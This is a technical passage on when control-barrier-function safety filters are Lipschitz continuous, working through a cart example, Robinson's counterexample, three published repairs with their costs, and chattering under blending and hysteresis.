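For a cart whose command $u$ is its speed, setting $h=0.9-x$ gives the constraint $u\le\alpha(0.9-x)$. If the policy outputs 1 m/s and $\alpha$ is 10 per second, the filter reduces the command linearly from 1 m/s at $x=0.8$ m to 0 at $x=0.9$ m, so the filtered policy has a Lipschitz constant of 10 per second. With $\alpha=100$ per second, the filter intervenes only in the last centimetre, and the constant is 100 per second. Later intervention makes the policy steeper, and an abrupt override corresponds to an infinite $\alpha$.

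With several constraints, the command usually has no simple formula, but Mestres and colleagues collected conditions under which it is still a regular function of the state. The table applies to filters like the one above whose constraints are linear in the command and vary smoothly with the state. A constraint is active if it holds with equality at the chosen command.

| Condition at a state | Command as a function of the state |
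|---|---|
| The gradients of the active constraints with respect to the command are linearly independent | Locally Lipschitz |
| Some command satisfies all constraints strictly, and there is one command variable | Locally Lipschitz |
| Some command satisfies all constraints strictly, and there are several command variables | Hölder continuous, but not always locally Lipschitz |
| No command satisfies all constraints strictly | Can jump or grow without limit |

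A function is locally Lipschitz if it has a finite Lipschitz constant in some region around each state. On a closed and bounded set of states, one finite constant then holds for the whole set, but the theorems don't give its size.

Slater's condition holds when some command satisfies all constraints strictly. An engineer can test it at a given state by solving a linear program, without computing the filter's command.

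One example in the paper shows the filter's output jumping where Slater's condition fails. The desired command is $u=2$, and the filter must satisfy $xu\le 0$. For $x\le 0$ it can output 2, but for any positive $x$, however small, the closest allowed command is 0. At $x=0$ every command satisfies the constraint with equality, so none satisfies it strictly.

In another example, the command has almost no effect on the constraint near certain states. The constraint is $a(x)+2x_2^3u\le 0$, and $a$ is about $2x_2$ near the state $(1,0)$. For small positive $x_2$, the filter therefore needs a command of about $-1/x_2^2$. This is −100 at $x_2=0.1$ and −10,000 at $x_2=0.01$, and it exceeds what any motor can deliver as $x_2$ approaches 0.

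### Robinson's counterexample

Slater's condition and smooth data are not enough for a Lipschitz filter with several commands. Robinson showed this in 1982 with a problem in four command variables. Agrawal, Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Reformulations of Quadratic Programs for Lipschitz Continuity*, give a version with two. The filter chooses the smallest command $(u_1,u_2)$ that satisfies

$$u_1\ge 1,\qquad u_1+x_1u_2\ge 1+x_2 .$$

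The command $(2+|x_2|,\,0)$ always satisfies both strictly.

Suppose $x_1$ is small and positive. If $x_2=0$, the best command is $(1,0)$. If $x_2$ is slightly positive, the command must contribute an additional $x_2$. Increasing $u_2$ from zero barely raises the objective at first, because the objective is quadratic, but each unit of $u_2$ contributes only $x_1$. The filter therefore chooses $u_2=x_2/x_1$, as long as $x_2$ is at most $x_1^2$.

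The states $(s,0)$ and $(s,s^2/2)$ are $s^2/2$ apart, and $u_2$ is 0 at the first and $s/2$ at the second, so the ratio of the change in $u_2$ to the distance is $1/s$. This ratio is 100 at $s=0.01$ and 1,000 at $s=0.001$, and it grows without bound as $s$ approaches 0, so $u_2$ has no finite Lipschitz constant near $(0,0)$. This happens because the two constraints become parallel at $x_1=0$. When two lines are nearly parallel, a small shift of one moves their crossing point a long way.

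Mestres and colleagues point out that a standard theorem seems to contradict this example, because it says the solution is Lipschitz. In that theorem, "Lipschitz" means a weaker property, which only limits how much the solution changes between one fixed state and nearby states. Robinson's problem has this property at $(0,0)$, since the command changes at most in proportion to the distance from that point. This isn't enough for a transfer bound, which compares the real state with the model's state, because neither has to be $(0,0)$.

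Losing Lipschitz continuity has consequences even without model error. Mestres and colleagues let $x_1$ grow at a rate of 1/2 and $x_2$ at the rate given by the corresponding command in Robinson's problem. Starting from $(0,0)$, the system has two valid trajectories, one in which $x_2$ stays at 0 and another in which it grows as $t^2/8$.

If the safe set is all states with $x_2\le 0$, motion at its boundary never points outwards, which is the condition a barrier function enforces. Yet one of the two trajectories leaves the set at once and reaches $x_2=0.125$ after one second. The usual safety theorem excludes such cases by assuming unique trajectories, which locally Lipschitz filters guarantee.

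### Three repairs and their costs

*Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions*, by Schneeberger, Mastellone and Dörfler (2024), presents a filter that adjusts an existing controller's output only outside a region of normal operation. Schneeberger and colleagues prove that the filter is locally Lipschitz on the safe set, assuming that the active constraints are linearly independent in every state. They applied it to a simulated power converter with limits on voltage and current.

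They argue that the assumption is easy to check and holds for almost all choices of polynomial constraints, but it still has to be checked in each case. In the two-command example, the constraints are parallel along the line $x_1=0$ and both active at one point on it. A small change to their coefficients moves that point but does not remove it. Near such a point the constant is finite but large, about 100 where the constraints are 0.01 radians from parallel.

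A common way to ensure independence is to add slack variables, which let the filter violate a constraint in exchange for a penalty. Schneeberger and colleagues warn that this can compromise safety. For the cart with $\alpha=10$ and a proposed speed of 1 m/s, suppose the filter minimises $(u-1)^2+100\,\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the amount by which $u$ exceeds its limit. The cart then comes to rest 1 mm past 0.9, which is harmless if the engineer has left enough margin.

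Agrawal and colleagues avoid conditions on the constraints altogether. They assume that the engineer knows a fallback command that always satisfies the constraints and is a Lipschitz function of the state. Around the fallback they draw the largest ball that fits inside the constraints, and the filter picks the point in the ball closest to the proposed command. This gives a formula: start at the fallback and move towards the proposed command until reaching it or the edge of the ball. The filter's constant is at most

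$$K_{\text{prop}}+2K_{\text{fall}}+K_r,$$

where $K_{\text{prop}}$, $K_{\text{fall}}$ and $K_r$ are the constants of the proposed command, the fallback and the ball's radius. Of the three repairs, only this one gives an explicit number for use in a transfer bound.

The drawback is that the filter rejects many safe commands. In the two-command example at $x_1=1$, $x_2=0.5$, the best command is $(1,\,0.5)$, with length 1.12. The ball around the fallback $(2.5,\,0)$ makes the filter choose about $(1.79,\,0)$ instead, which is 60 per cent longer. For the cart at 0.89 with $\alpha=10$ and a fallback of standing still, the ball contains only speeds of up to 0.1 m/s in either direction, so the filter would reduce a proposal to back away from the wall at 1 m/s to 0.1 m/s. A fallback further from the constraints leaves more room, and Agrawal and colleagues suggest two general ways to construct one.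 They also propose a less restrictive version of the filter, but whether it is Lipschitz is an open question.

The third repair limits how fast the command changes over time. In *Safety-Critical Control with Guaranteed Lipschitz Continuity via Filtered Control Barrier Functions*, Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025) treat the command as part of the state and let the filter choose the command's rate of change rather than the command itself. Their motivating example is a vehicle that drives at constant speed towards a round obstacle and can only steer. As its heading gets closer to the obstacle's centre, steering has less effect on its distance from the obstacle, and the turning rate that the ordinary filter requires grows without limit.

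A command that changes at a limited rate is Lipschitz in time, but a transfer bound needs a command that is Lipschitz in the state. Suppose a cart travels at 1 m/s and the shield brakes it at 5 m/s² above some position. Two carts that start just either side of that position are 1 mm apart after 0.02 seconds, compared with 40 mm if the shield instantly reversed the velocity to −1 m/s. The jump is 40 times smaller, but the closed-loop constant is still infinite. The cart also needs 0.1 m to stop, so the shield has to intervene that much earlier. The safety theorem of Liu and colleagues requires the rate of change to be Lipschitz, which is the original requirement applied to the command's derivative. They acknowledge that the command may still show small oscillations.

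Steepness also affects how well a network can learn safe behaviour from examples. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that optimal controllers depend more steeply on the task when they have to be safe, and their estimates for small linear systems support this. But the ratio in their theorem can fall below 1. The theorem also concerns changes in the task, not the state, so it doesn't apply to the closed-loop constant of a shielded policy.

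### Chattering

The cart that alternates between 0.795 and 0.895 forever is chattering, switching rapidly between two commands at the boundary of an override. Liu and colleagues note that such abrupt changes wear out actuators and undermine the assumptions behind the system model. Schneeberger and colleagues cite avoiding chattering as one reason to want a Lipschitz filter.

A filter with a finite Lipschitz constant can still cause overshoot when a computer updates the command at intervals. Suppose the cart's filter allows a speed of $\alpha(0.9-x)$ and holds the command for $\tau$ seconds. Each update then multiplies the distance to 0.9 by $1-\alpha\tau$. With $\alpha=100$ per second and $\tau=5$ ms, the factor is 0.5 and the cart approaches 0.9 without crossing it. With $\alpha=500$, the factor is −1.5 and the cart moves back and forth across 0.9. Avoiding overshoot requires $\alpha\tau\le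 1$, so the update interval limits how late the filter can intervene.

Blending replaces the switch with a gradual change. For the cart that moves 0.1 forward or back, the displacement could fall linearly from 0.1 to −0.1 across a band of width $b$ centred on 0.8. The next position, as a function of the current one, then has slope $1-0.2/b$ inside the band and 1 outside it.

| Width of the band | Closed-loop constant | Shield first intervenes at | Behaviour near 0.8 |
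|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19 | 0.795 | Chatters |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.775 | Chatters |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.75 | Oscillates without growing or shrinking |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.7 | Settles in one step |

Narrow blending gives the policy a finite Lipschitz constant but does not stop the chatter. To stop it, the shield has to intervene while the cart is still well inside the region where the original policy is safe.

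Blending can also be unsafe. If a robot can avoid a pillar by moving 1 m to the left or 1 m to the right, the average of the two moves takes it into the pillar. A blend of safe actions is guaranteed to be safe only if the set of safe actions is convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its members. Even then, blending a safe action with the policy's unsafe proposal may produce an unsafe action, so the result needs a separate check.

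Hysteresis uses different thresholds for starting and ending the override. Suppose the shield starts to reverse the cart above 0.8 and stops only below 0.5. A cart that starts at 0.795 then moves back and forth between 0.895 and 0.495, changing direction every four steps instead of every step. A small error in the starting position can still grow. If the model's cart starts at 0.805, it is 0.19 away from the real one for four steps, then 0.01 away for four steps, and the pattern repeats. The shield also has to store whether it is currently overriding. A cart at 0.7 may move either way depending on that value, so the state in any closed-loop analysis has to include it.

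Predictive controllers plan several commands, apply the first and then plan again, which lets a filter start correcting earlier. Mestres and colleagues treat this as the same kind of optimisation problem, with the whole sequence as the unknown. Their conditions apply to linear systems with suitable objectives and limits, although a plan of 20 steps with three limits each has 60 constraints that could become parallel. With nonlinear dynamics, the problem may not be convex and can have several equally good solutions. For example, two plans that pass a pillar on opposite sides may be equally good, and a tiny change in the state then decides which one the controller follows.
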